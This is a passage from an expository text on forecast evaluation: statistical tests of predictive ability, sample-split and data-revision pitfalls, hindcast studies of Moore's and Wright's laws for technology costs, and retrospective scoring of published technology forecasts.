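Because the statistic uses only the errors, it works for forecasts from any source, including surveys, markets and personal judgement. For the same reason, it does not establish which of two models is true. The gas supplier in the previous section has poor weather forecasts, so a Diebold–Mariano test on enough winters would favour the equation without temperature, even though temperature affects gas sales.

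The usual ±1.96 thresholds do not apply when one model contains the other, as when an economist adds a predictor to a benchmark. If the predictor is useless, its true coefficient is zero, and the two models would make identical forecasts if the economist knew the true coefficients. The loss difference would then always be zero, leaving no variation to divide by. In practice the forecasts differ slightly, but only because the economist has to estimate the coefficients. Clark and McCracken describe test statistics for this case, with thresholds that the tester can find by simulation.

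### The dispute over what a hindcast adds

Supporters of testing on withheld data make two main arguments. A researcher who tries enough models will find one that fits the past by accident, and testing it on data not used in the fit should expose it. A relationship may also hold for decades and then break down, and a fit to the whole period can hide the break if the relationship held in most years. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, who studied whether advertising helps to predict consumer spending, argued in 1980 that a sound test of predictive ability must rely mainly on out-of-sample performance. Meese and Rogoff reported that exchange-rate models that fitted well failed out of sample, which seemed to confirm this.

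Inoue and Kilian (2002) challenged both arguments in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, a working paper published as a journal article in 2005. They considered a researcher who wants to know whether one variable helps to predict another at all. They called a test unreliable if it finds nonexistent relationships more often than its stated error rate, such as 5 per cent. Adding useless variables always improves the fit, but standard significance tests already allow for this. A standard test on the full data is therefore as reliable as a hindcast, provided that the researcher fixed the model beforehand.

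Results are biased when researchers try several models and report the best. Inoue and Kilian pointed out that this can happen with a hindcast too, because a researcher who sees how well a model did on the "withheld" data can try another before publishing. Even if nobody cheats, the same bias arises when several researchers each test one predictor and journals publish only the successes. The remedy in either case is a stricter threshold that accounts for the search.

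With the right thresholds, both kinds of test produce false positives equally often, so the choice between them depends on power, the probability of detecting a relationship that exists. A hindcast scores a model on only part of the data, which usually reduces power. As a rough guide, a standard test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relationship in 100 observations has about a 50 per cent chance in 50. In Inoue and Kilian's simulations, which covered splits from 30 to 70 per cent of the data, full-sample tests were more powerful in every case with one candidate predictor. When the researcher had also searched over a second, useless predictor, a full-sample test for an effect in a known direction was still always more powerful, but one for an effect in either direction was sometimes less powerful than a rolling hindcast.

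They concluded that economists may have wrongly rejected many forecasting models because of weak out-of-sample results. But their calculations are approximations for large samples, and they warned that researchers would need to check the power of their tests case by case.

The two sides disagree more deeply about relationships that change over time. Inoue and Kilian cite work by Clark and McCracken on a predictor that has an effect in only part of the sample. Given enough data, the standard full-sample test will detect the effect, while a hindcast may miss it. Inoue and Kilian count this in favour of the full-sample test, which is correct if the aim is to establish that the predictor once mattered. But a forecaster needs the relationship to hold now. If it held for the first thirty years and vanished in the last ten, the full-sample test will detect a relationship that was real but is no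 longer useful, and a hindcast over the last ten years would have been a better guide. Inoue and Kilian accept that out-of-sample tests may suit questions about what a forecaster could have exploited at the time.

Diebold objected to the way other researchers had used his own test. He had designed it to compare forecasts, but many economists were using it to compare models, by splitting the data and generating artificial forecasts for the later part. Better methods for that purpose use all the data and penalise complexity. One is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and another is the Schwarz criterion (SIC). For a linear regression with normally distributed errors, they rank models by

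AIC: MSE × e^(2k/T)  SIC: MSE × T^(k/T)

MSE is the mean squared error of the fit to the full data, k the number of coefficients and T the number of observations. The model with the lowest value is chosen. With 50 observations, a five-coefficient model must have an MSE more than 11 per cent below that of a two-coefficient model to be chosen under AIC, and more than 21 per cent below under SIC. The penalty offsets the automatic improvement in fit from extra coefficients, so the tester need not withhold any data.

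Hansen and Timmermann later strengthened this argument in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*. They proved that, in large samples, common statistics for comparing out-of-sample forecasts are equivalent to conventional test statistics. Diebold wrote on his blog that, at least in the settings they considered, splitting the data to compare models reduces power and brings no extra benefit.

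These arguments are strong when the models are few, explicit and stable, and weaker otherwise. Diebold acknowledges that his comparison of two models assumes that one of them is true, although AIC has a justification that does not require that assumption. He also notes that comparing models whose relationships may change is an open problem, and that in small samples no method, including those he prefers, is safe from a researcher who searches for a particular result. An information criterion cannot score a panel of experts, because it needs a model whose coefficients can be counted.

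Diebold still sees a use for hindcasts in studying when and why one model outperformed another. He cites Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, who used out-of-sample methods to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. A hindcast also shows how large a user's errors would have been, which a ranking of models does not.

### Choosing the date that gives the best result

A researcher who splits the data can also search over the date of the split. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect of this search when a benchmark is compared with a rival model that adds one useless predictor. A test at the 5 per cent level should favour the rival 5 per cent of the time. If the researcher tries every split between 10 and 90 per cent of the data and reports the one most favourable to the rival, this rate rises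 to 15 per cent.

Late splits carry the greatest risk of a false success. Trying only split points between 80 and 90 per cent of the way through the data produces a false success more than 10 per cent of the time. A late split leaves a short test period, in which a few lucky forecasts can decide the result. Real predictive ability is easiest to detect with an early split, which leaves a longer test period. Hansen and Timmermann note that researchers nevertheless tend to use most of their data for the first estimate.

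Their remedy is to run the test at every split in the range, take the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this favourable if the extra predictor is useless), and compare it with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below about 1.3 per cent to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Hansen and Timmermann applied this to monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. The benchmark was the average return so far. The model often appeared to beat the benchmark, with p-values below 5 or 10 per cent, when the test period started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not when it started earlier or later. Its smallest p-value was 3.4 per cent, which looks significant on its own but rises to more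 than 10 per cent after the correction. A second model used the dividend yield. Its smallest p-value was below 0.1 per cent, and its result remained significant after the correction.

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, addressed the same problem for the length of the estimation window. Studies of monthly exchange rates had used windows of 120 months and of 216 months, usually reporting only one. A researcher who tries several lengths and reports the best will find too many successes, but one who picks a single length arbitrarily may miss a relationship that another would reveal. Rossi and Inoue computed the test statistic for every window length in a range, suggesting 15 to 85 per cent of the data, and then used either the largest value or the average, each with its own threshold. Although the method corrects for the search across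 windows, applying it to exchange rates strengthened the evidence that economic models could beat the random walk, in several cases because of short windows.

Both remedies correct for a researcher's search over one choice, but not for having also tried other predictors, horizons or error measures.

### Revised data

Croushore and Stark (2001) built a data set of past vintages for the US economy to keep later revisions out of hindcasts. The first vintage contains the quarterly and monthly data available to a forecaster on 15 November 1965, and later vintages do the same for later dates.

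An invented example shows how data revisions can mislead. A statistical office first reports that the economy grew by 1 per cent in a quarter, and two years later raises the figure to 3 per cent. Growth in the following quarter is also 3 per cent. A tester who uses the revised data finds that the rule "growth will stay the same" was exactly right. A forecaster who followed the rule at the time would have predicted 1 per cent and missed by 2 percentage points.

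By 2001, economists routinely judged new models by out-of-sample performance, but Croushore and Stark observed that they almost always used the latest data to do so. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001) showed that common measures of forecast error can be deceptively low when the tester uses the latest data instead of the original vintages. Croushore and Stark were particularly concerned about comparisons between a new model and forecasts people had issued at the time, such as answers to a survey, whose respondents had only the original figures.

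Eleven years later, Diebold found that researchers still rarely used vintages when comparing models out of sample. He noted that the problem does not arise for series that nobody revises, such as many financial prices. It can arise for a history of technology costs if its compilers later correct old values or fill gaps with estimates based on later years.

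## Technology cost curves tested on their own past, 2008 to 2018

Economists were testing their models on withheld data by the late 1940s, but few people did the same for the curves engineers and planners used to forecast technology costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell steadily as more were built. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group applied the idea to the total unit cost of other products, and energy planners later extended such curves into the future to judge which technologies deserved support.

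Write y for the logarithm of a technology's unit cost and x for the logarithm of its cumulative production. With natural logarithms, a change of 0.01 is about 1 per cent. Both of the main laws are then straight lines:

Moore's law: y = a + μt  Wright's law: y = a + ωx

Here t is the year, μ is the yearly change in log cost, and ω is the exponent that links cost to cumulative production. Both μ and ω are negative if the technology is getting cheaper. For solar modules ω is about −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 23 per cent (2^−0.38 ≈ 0.77).

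Four studies tested these laws with hindcasts. *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008) compared Wright's law with a time trend, following a 2007 working paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six laws. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculated how large the errors of Moore's law should be and tested the result. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) did the same for Wright's law. The last two appeared in journals in 2016 and 2018, respectively.

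| Study | Technologies | Data for each fit | Horizons | Hindcasts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberth (working paper) | 12, with 12 to 29 data points each | All points so far, starting with two | 1 to 6 doublings of cumulative production | Up to 130 at one doubling | Time trend, in the 2008 article only |
| Nagy and colleagues | 62, with 10 to 39 years each | All earlier years | Every later year in the series | 37,745 for five laws, or 7,549 each | The laws with one another |
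| Farmer and Lafond | 53, with 8 to 79 years each | Latest 6 years | Mainly 1 to 20 years | 8,212, of which 6,391 up to 20 years | Actual errors with predicted errors |
| Lafond and colleagues | 51, with 8 to 78 years each | Latest 6 years | Mainly 1 to 20 years | About 7,800 per law, of which about 6,000 up to 20 years | Wright's law with Moore's law |

The figures in the last row follow from the lengths of the series. All four studies used cost histories compiled afterward, so none reproduced the data a forecaster had at the time.

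### Forecasting the cost at a given amount of production

Alberth tested Wright's law on technologies ranging from Ford's Model T to memory chips. He fitted it to the first two points of each series, forecast the cost after one to six further doublings of cumulative production, then added the next point and repeated the procedure. He measured the horizon in production instead of years, so each forecast was conditional on production reaching a given level, "without knowing in which year it will be reached". A doubling typically took two to six years.

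The logarithmic errors averaged close to zero, but the forecasts were still too optimistic in dollar terms, because costs of half and double the forecast are equal and opposite errors on a log scale. If the forecast is $100 and the actual cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200, the log errors cancel, but the average cost is $125. Only four technologies had records long enough to test forecasts six doublings ahead.

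An unbiased method can still be inaccurate. Forecasts of the cost of electricity from combined-cycle gas turbines, made two doublings (eight to nine years) ahead, ranged from 18 per cent below the actual cost to 10 per cent above it. The cost fell only from 4.3 to 3.37 cents per kilowatt-hour over the 16-year record, so the worst error was nearly as large as the entire decline.

Planners often use the curve to estimate how much extra they must spend on an expensive new technology before it can compete with the old one. Small errors in the slope change that total greatly. For Brazilian ethanol, the curve's estimate came within a factor of ten of the actual total only after producers had received about 70 per cent of the extra money.

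The working paper did not compare the curve with any simpler rule. In the 2008 article, Alberth added forecasts based on time and found those based on cumulative capacity "vastly superior". None of the later studies found nearly as large a gap. One possible reason for Alberth's result is that cumulative capacity takes longer to double as a technology matures. A time trend fitted to the early, fast years will then forecast too steep a fall in cost, whereas a forecast using Wright's law reflects the slowdown because it is based on production figures.

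### Six laws and the one that fitted too well

Nagy and colleagues collected every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. For each year in each series, they fitted the laws to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. Because the laws use different inputs, some forecasts used more information from after the forecast date than others.

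| Law | Log cost depends on | Later values supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | The year | None, since the date is known in advance |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Annual production | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | Both |
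| Nordhaus | The year and cumulative production | Cumulative production |

The Nordhaus model combines Moore's and Wright's laws, so it cannot fit past data worse than either. It fitted well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

The likely cause is that time and cumulative production rise together. Suppose log cumulative production grows by exactly 0.3 a year and log cost falls by 0.1 a year. The model's predicted yearly change in log cost is its coefficient on time plus 0.3 times its coefficient on production. Coefficients of −0.1 on time and 0 on production fit the past data perfectly, but so do 0 and −0.33, or +0.2 and −1. If production growth later slows to 0.2 a year, the first pair still predicts a yearly fall of 0.1, the second predicts 0.067, and the third predicts no fall at all. With real data, random noise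 in a few years of observations determines which pair the regression selects.

For the other five laws, Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the absolute error, measured in base-10 logarithms, rose roughly linearly with the forecast horizon. It started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With a starting value of 0.17 and a rise of 0.025 a year, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

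Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. In the test of how fast errors grow with the horizon, Moore's law was borderline significantly worse than Wright's law at the 5 per cent level. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, and the model of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

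This ranking compares an ex ante test of Moore's law with an ex post test of Wright's law, which used production figures that a forecaster would not have had. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that anyone who forecasts from production must first forecast production. Wright's law won narrowly, but that does not establish that a forecaster would have done better with it.

### Moore's law as a random walk

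Nagy and colleagues fitted each law as a line through the whole record and forecast from the line, even if the latest cost lay well above or below it. Farmer and Lafond forecast from the latest cost instead. Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In this model, log cost changes each year by a constant μ plus a random shock nₜ with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price by 10 per cent this year, the forecasts for all later years also rise by 10 per cent. Farmer and Lafond found that this model gave more accurate forecasts on average than the fitted line, especially at short horizons.

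To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average yearly change over the last m years, μ̂, and extended it from the latest value:

ŷₜ₊τ = yₜ + μ̂τ

This is the rule from the rolling test in the previous section, applied to logarithms and with a fixed window. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves an error with two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

The second part is the sum of the shocks that occur after the forecast. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum of τ shocks has a variance of K²τ. This part would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend.

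The first part comes from misjudging the trend. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The future shocks are independent of the past ones, so the two variances add up:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the fitting window. Beyond that point, most of the expected squared error comes from error in the estimated trend. The table uses K = 0.15, roughly the value for solar modules, and gives the typical error (one standard deviation) as a factor. It compares a trend estimated from 5 yearly changes with one estimated from 33, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar.

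| Horizon | Future shocks, τ | Trend error, τ²/m, with m = 5 | Typical error with m = 5 | Typical error with m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 2.27 | 1.72 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 4.48 | 2.34 |

Farmer and Lafond used only five changes because a short window leaves more years to forecast, and they were testing the error formula rather than looking for the best forecast. The formula also let them pool technologies as different as transistors and beer, since dividing each error by its predicted size puts the errors on one scale. However, they had to estimate K from the same five changes. With so few changes (m = 5), the expected squared error relative to the estimated K² is (m − 1)/(m − 3) = 2 times as large as it would be with the true K.

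Their 8,212 hindcasts contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because they overlap. Long series also dominate, since a series of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 hindcasts. The 79-year record for American milk supplies 2,701 of them, which is a third of the total and a fifth of those that look up to 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond reported that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. To allow for the overlap, they simulated many artificial copies of the data set, ran the same hindcasts on each copy, and compared the range of results with the result from the real data.

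The real errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

If θ is 0.63, a surprise increase of 10 per cent this year brings a further increase of about 6 per cent next year. Over long horizons, this makes the error variance about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) times what it would be if shocks of the same yearly size were independent. With θ = 0.63, the multiple is 1.9, which nearly closes the gap.

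The forecast errors followed the predicted distribution quite closely, except that there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Longer fitting windows, of up to 16 years, reduced the errors about as much as the model predicted, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable in the series that were long enough to check.

### Wright's law with future production supplied

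Lafond and colleagues rewrote Wright's law in the same way, so that the change in cost depends on the change in cumulative production:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

Here ηₜ is the yearly shock, with standard deviation σ. They estimated ω from the latest five changes and forecast

ŷₜ₊τ = yₜ + ω̂(xₜ₊τ − xₜ)

The later information is xₜ₊τ, the realised cumulative production in the year being forecast. Lafond and colleagues wrote, "we assume that cumulative production is known in advance", and cited Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate study and Alberth as precedents.

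The exchange-rate study is an awkward precedent because its models failed even with realised values of their inputs, whereas Wright's law did well with them. Realised production may also contain information about cost. If a fall in price leads people to buy more, high production in the forecast year is partly a result of the low cost being predicted. Lafond and colleagues noted this reverse effect but left it out of their model.

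Their formula for the error variance also treats future production as known:

error variance = σ²(τ + S²/Q)

S is the total increase in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and Q is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the fitting window. If production grows at a constant rate r, then S = τr and Q = mr², so S²/Q = τ²/m and the formula reduces to the one for Moore's law.

If growth doubles after the forecast origin, S doubles and the second term quadruples. With a five-year window and a ten-year horizon, the expression in brackets rises from 30 to 90. Forecasts from Wright's law are therefore least certain when production speeds up sharply, which is often the goal when a government subsidises a technology.

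Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, despite using extra information. Its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, and Lafond and colleagues gave this advantage little weight. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Why knowing production helped so little

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws become the same if production grows exponentially. Suppose x grows by r each year and y changes by μ each year. Over any period, the change in y divided by the change in x is μ/r, so the data satisfy Wright's law with

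ω = μ/r

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated μ = −0.121 and r = 0.318. The ratio μ/r is −0.38, the same as the exponent they estimated directly. The ratio was also close to the exponent for most of their other technologies, and for those Nagy and colleagues studied. When the two match and production keeps growing at the same rate, knowing a future year's production does not improve a cost forecast based on the date alone.

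Cumulative production is smooth because each year adds only a part of the total. Suppose factories have made 1,000 units of a product and make 150 this year instead of the expected 100. Annual production is 50 per cent above expectation, but cumulative production is 1,150 instead of 1,100, a difference of only 4.5 per cent. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate rule for this smoothing. If log production grows by an average of g a year with a standard deviation of σ_q, the yearly growth of log cumulative production has a variance of about

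σ_q² × tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small values is almost equal to the value itself. With g and σ_q both equal to 0.1, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to about 0.022. In their data for methanol, it fell from 0.081 for annual production to 0.004 for cumulative production. Solar was less smooth, with 0.202 for annual production and 0.133 for cumulative production.

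Smooth growth also makes the exponent harder to estimate. The estimate depends on differences between years when production grew quickly and years when it grew slowly. If production grows at almost the same rate every year, there is little variation to use, and Wright's law gains no precision from its extra variable.

The near tie therefore reflects the history of these products. Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies with growing production, and Nagy and colleagues noted that annual production rarely fell much in their data. Such records contain few cases in which the two laws disagree, such as when a subsidy speeds up production or a recession stops it. Wright's law predicts that such a change will affect cost, while Moore's law predicts that it will not. The hindcasts cannot show which is right, and Lafond and colleagues stressed that nobody had established that production causes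 costs to fall. They also cited evidence against Wright's law from Magee and others, who found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

### The cost of not knowing production

A user of Wright's law has to forecast x, the log of cumulative production, and any error in that forecast is multiplied by ω in the forecast of log cost. For solar modules, ω = −0.38. If the forecaster overestimates the growth of x by 0.1 a year for ten years, x is too high by 10 × 0.1 = 1 and log cost is too low by 0.38. The forecast cost is then too low by a factor of e^0.38, or about 1.46, even if the exponent is exactly right and there are no shocks.

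An error of 0.1 a year corresponds to expecting cumulative production to grow by 37 per cent a year, the average in Lafond and colleagues' data, when it grows by 24 per cent. Forecasters have made such mistakes. Alberth described a 2004 review by Schaeffer of earlier cost projections for solar power, including some from experience curves. The projections were inaccurate partly because they assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50 per cent a year, would continue.

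The solar figures from Lafond and colleagues imply that the model's own error over ten years is typically about 0.60 in logarithms, or a factor of 1.8. If errors in forecasting production typically contribute 0.38 and are unrelated to the model's errors, the total is √(0.60² + 0.38²) = 0.71, or a factor of 2.0. Forecasting production therefore adds substantially to the error, but the model still contributes the larger part.

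Moore's law, like any time trend, implicitly assumes something about production, and would miss by the same 0.38 if cost depends on production. Its hindcasts include this kind of error, but hindcasts using Wright's law do not. The Wright's law study assumed in its own solar forecast that production would keep growing at its past rate, and the result was almost identical to a Moore's law forecast.

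### Leakage in the hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond fitted each trend only to data from before the forecast origin, but they used the full record to choose which technologies to test. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose average improvement over the whole series was not statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and two of Alberth's case studies, gas turbines and Brazilian ethanol.

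Suppose two products each become 10 per cent cheaper every year for six years. Over the next decade, the first continues to improve while the second returns to its original price. A forecaster in year six would have no reason to treat them differently. But a test for improvement over the full series keeps the first and is likely to drop the second, so the hindcasts omit one of the forecast failures they are meant to measure. This probably makes improvement look more persistent than it was.

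Farmer and Lafond defended the selection on the grounds that they were studying technologies that improve. They also pointed out that some of the remaining series contain clear breaks in trend, which contribute to the measured errors. When they repeated the analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies, errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way, but they left the 13 excluded series out of that check. Their defence works for a forecaster who already knows that a technology will keep improving, but forecasters usually want to find that out. Applying the significance test separately at each forecast origin would have avoided the leakage, although a test on five yearly changes would often miss a real trend.

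The hindcasts were supposed to test the model's error bars, but they also helped to set them through the choice of θ. Farmer and Lafond first estimated θ from the cost series and obtained an average of about 0.25. With that value, the predicted errors were too small, and the model failed their test of the error distribution. They then searched for the value that best matched the hindcast errors, which was 0.63, and the model passed.

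In their defence, Farmer and Lafond argued that five changes are far too few to estimate θ separately for each forecast. They had fitted only one number to more than 6,000 forecasts, and no single value was guaranteed to match the errors at 20 different horizons. This argument is reasonable for the growth of the errors, since changing θ moves the whole predicted curve up or down but barely affects its shape at long horizons. It is weaker for the size of the errors, because the forecasts overlap and come from only 53 series. Estimating θ on half of the technologies and testing it on the other half would have been a cleaner check.

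This choice has limited practical effect. The central forecasts do not depend on θ, and the higher value widens the error bars by only about 14 per cent at long horizons. Using the higher value makes the forecasts more cautious, whereas dropping the 13 technologies probably made them less cautious.

Lafond and colleagues started from the same 53 technologies, so their sample depends on the same selection. They removed DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They set the carry-over between years to 0.19, an average of estimates from the full cost series. They also tried matching it to the forecast errors, which suggested about 0.4, but that value changed with the window and the forecast horizon.

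Later data also leaks into the hindcasts through the production figures. Most records begin after a product is already on sale, so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production by dividing the first recorded year's production by the average growth rate over the entire series. If a product starts at 100 units a year and grows by 10 per cent a year throughout, the estimate of earlier production is 1,000 units. If growth later slows and the full-series average is only 5 per cent, the estimate is 2,000. The estimate of past experience used in an early hindcast therefore depends on later growth, which affects the calculated exponent. Lafond and colleagues found that constructing the production figures slightly differently made little difference to the overall results, but described their method as largely untested.

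### A database of published curves

Even a hindcast without leakage can only test the technologies in its data. The last three studies drew mainly on the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and others assembled at the Santa Fe Institute, largely from published research on experience curves. Researchers are more likely to publish a cost curve for a product that became cheaper and sold in large numbers than for one that failed. Alberth gave a similar warning about his own 12 technologies, all of which had succeeded to some degree.

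Lafond and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was probably strongly biased and that this limited how far their results apply to other technologies. Adding more series from the same literature would not correct the bias. The simulated data sets would not correct it either, because they reproduce only the technologies in the database and not those that nobody recorded.

The database is also concentrated in one industry and period. Farmer and Lafond classified 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, and many of those series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the 1973 oil price rise, which increased the cost of many chemical raw materials. A test on these series therefore provides little evidence of how the forecasts would have performed during that shock.

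## Published technology and energy forecasts meet their outcomes, 2002 to 2026

Forecasts made in advance avoid the leakage that can affect hindcasts, so archives of old forecasts should hold the best ex ante evidence on technology forecasting. But someone has to decide years later what each forecast meant, which forecasts to include, and how accurate a forecast must be to count as correct.

In an early study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

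### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how eight judges from industry and universities independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or a 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, a 3 that it had not arrived yet, and a 4 or a 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

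About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than half in any of the other eight fields. The judges gave some of their best marks to "pervasive business use of computers" and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation. Albright asked whether Moore's law had made computing easier to predict than other fields. The scores fit that explanation but do not test it, since the forecasters may instead have known more about computers.

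The averaging rule can hide disagreement. If four judges give a forecast a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is 2 and the forecast passes, even though half the panel thinks the event has not happened. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) noted that the judges differed widely in how many forecasts they accepted and agreed least on ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

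Muehlhauser also noted that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was. Without that baseline, 45 per cent could reflect good judgement on hard questions or poor judgement on easy ones. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess, because they added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations and described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the main list was more likely than that, they should have expected more than 83 of the 100 to arrive. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, though he conceded that the book is ambiguous about how far it was meant to predict.

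### Hit rates by method

A panel's scores depend on who is on it, so later researchers tried to set scoring rules in advance and apply them to many documents. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts on nine attributes and found that only method and forecast horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-horizon forecasts were more accurate than long-horizon ones. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting timing. Events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later.

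New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that that project verified 310 forecasts and that an extension in 2012 raised the total to 1,055. The extension started with 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, so more than half dropped out before scoring.

Mullins (2018), one of Fye's co-authors, later scored forecasts of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. The forecasts came from 16 documents, dated 1964 to 2000, on subjects from technology to population. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 could happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, the event had to happen within that range instead. Of the 435 forecasts her team could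 verify, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded.

| Method | Successes | Forecasts verified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Two further methods had only seven and eight forecasts each, too few to compare.

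The ranking is largely a comparison of documents, which makes it weaker support for trend extrapolation than it appears. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, and all 37 qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Within the quantitative group, 19 of 28 forecasts in another NASA report succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 in a United Nations report on agriculture, a wider gap than the one between quantitative methods and experts. These figures don't show whether the RAND experts did badly because they were experts, because of what they were asked, or because of how they worded their answers. Some of their forecasts seemed to describe things that already existed in 1964, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, and Mullins suspected that her team had misunderstood those forecasts.

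The scoring window also affects the comparison between horizons because it widened with the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a thirty-year forecast to within nine. Mullins found success rates of 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond 20 years, and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. Similar success rates under a widening window mean the typical error in years grew with the horizon.

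Mullins reported that every method did better than an uninformed guess. That is a low standard, and the study did not include a harder naive benchmark, such as assuming that past growth would repeat.

### The forecasts that nobody could score

Mullins could verify only 57 per cent of the 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, for lack of time or reliable records. The success rate for the full set would be 20 per cent if all the unverified forecasts had failed and 63 per cent if they had all succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true rate could easily differ from the 35 per cent found among verified forecasts by more than some of the gaps between methods. The client, now called Coefficient Giving, had also chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour, so they are not a representative sample of the forecasts published in those years.

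Other forecasts are too vague to score. Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, found this true of most of Alvin Toffler's predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, but mainly because he made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. Scoring forecasters by hit rate alone rewards this kind of caution because it ignores how difficult each prediction was.

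Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose for its annual lists in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors had consulted experts and expected the first ten to have a profound effect on the economy "soon". They gave no date and no measure of success, so the results depend heavily on the scorer's choices. Funk judged the technologies by market size, mostly in 2015, and excluded seven, including "untangling code" and "enviromatics", as too broad to match with any market data.

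| Market size required | Picks that reached it | Share of the 33 scored |
|---|---|---|
| More than $10 billion | 4 | 12% |
| More than $1 billion | 12 | 36% |
| More than $100 million | 19 | 58% |

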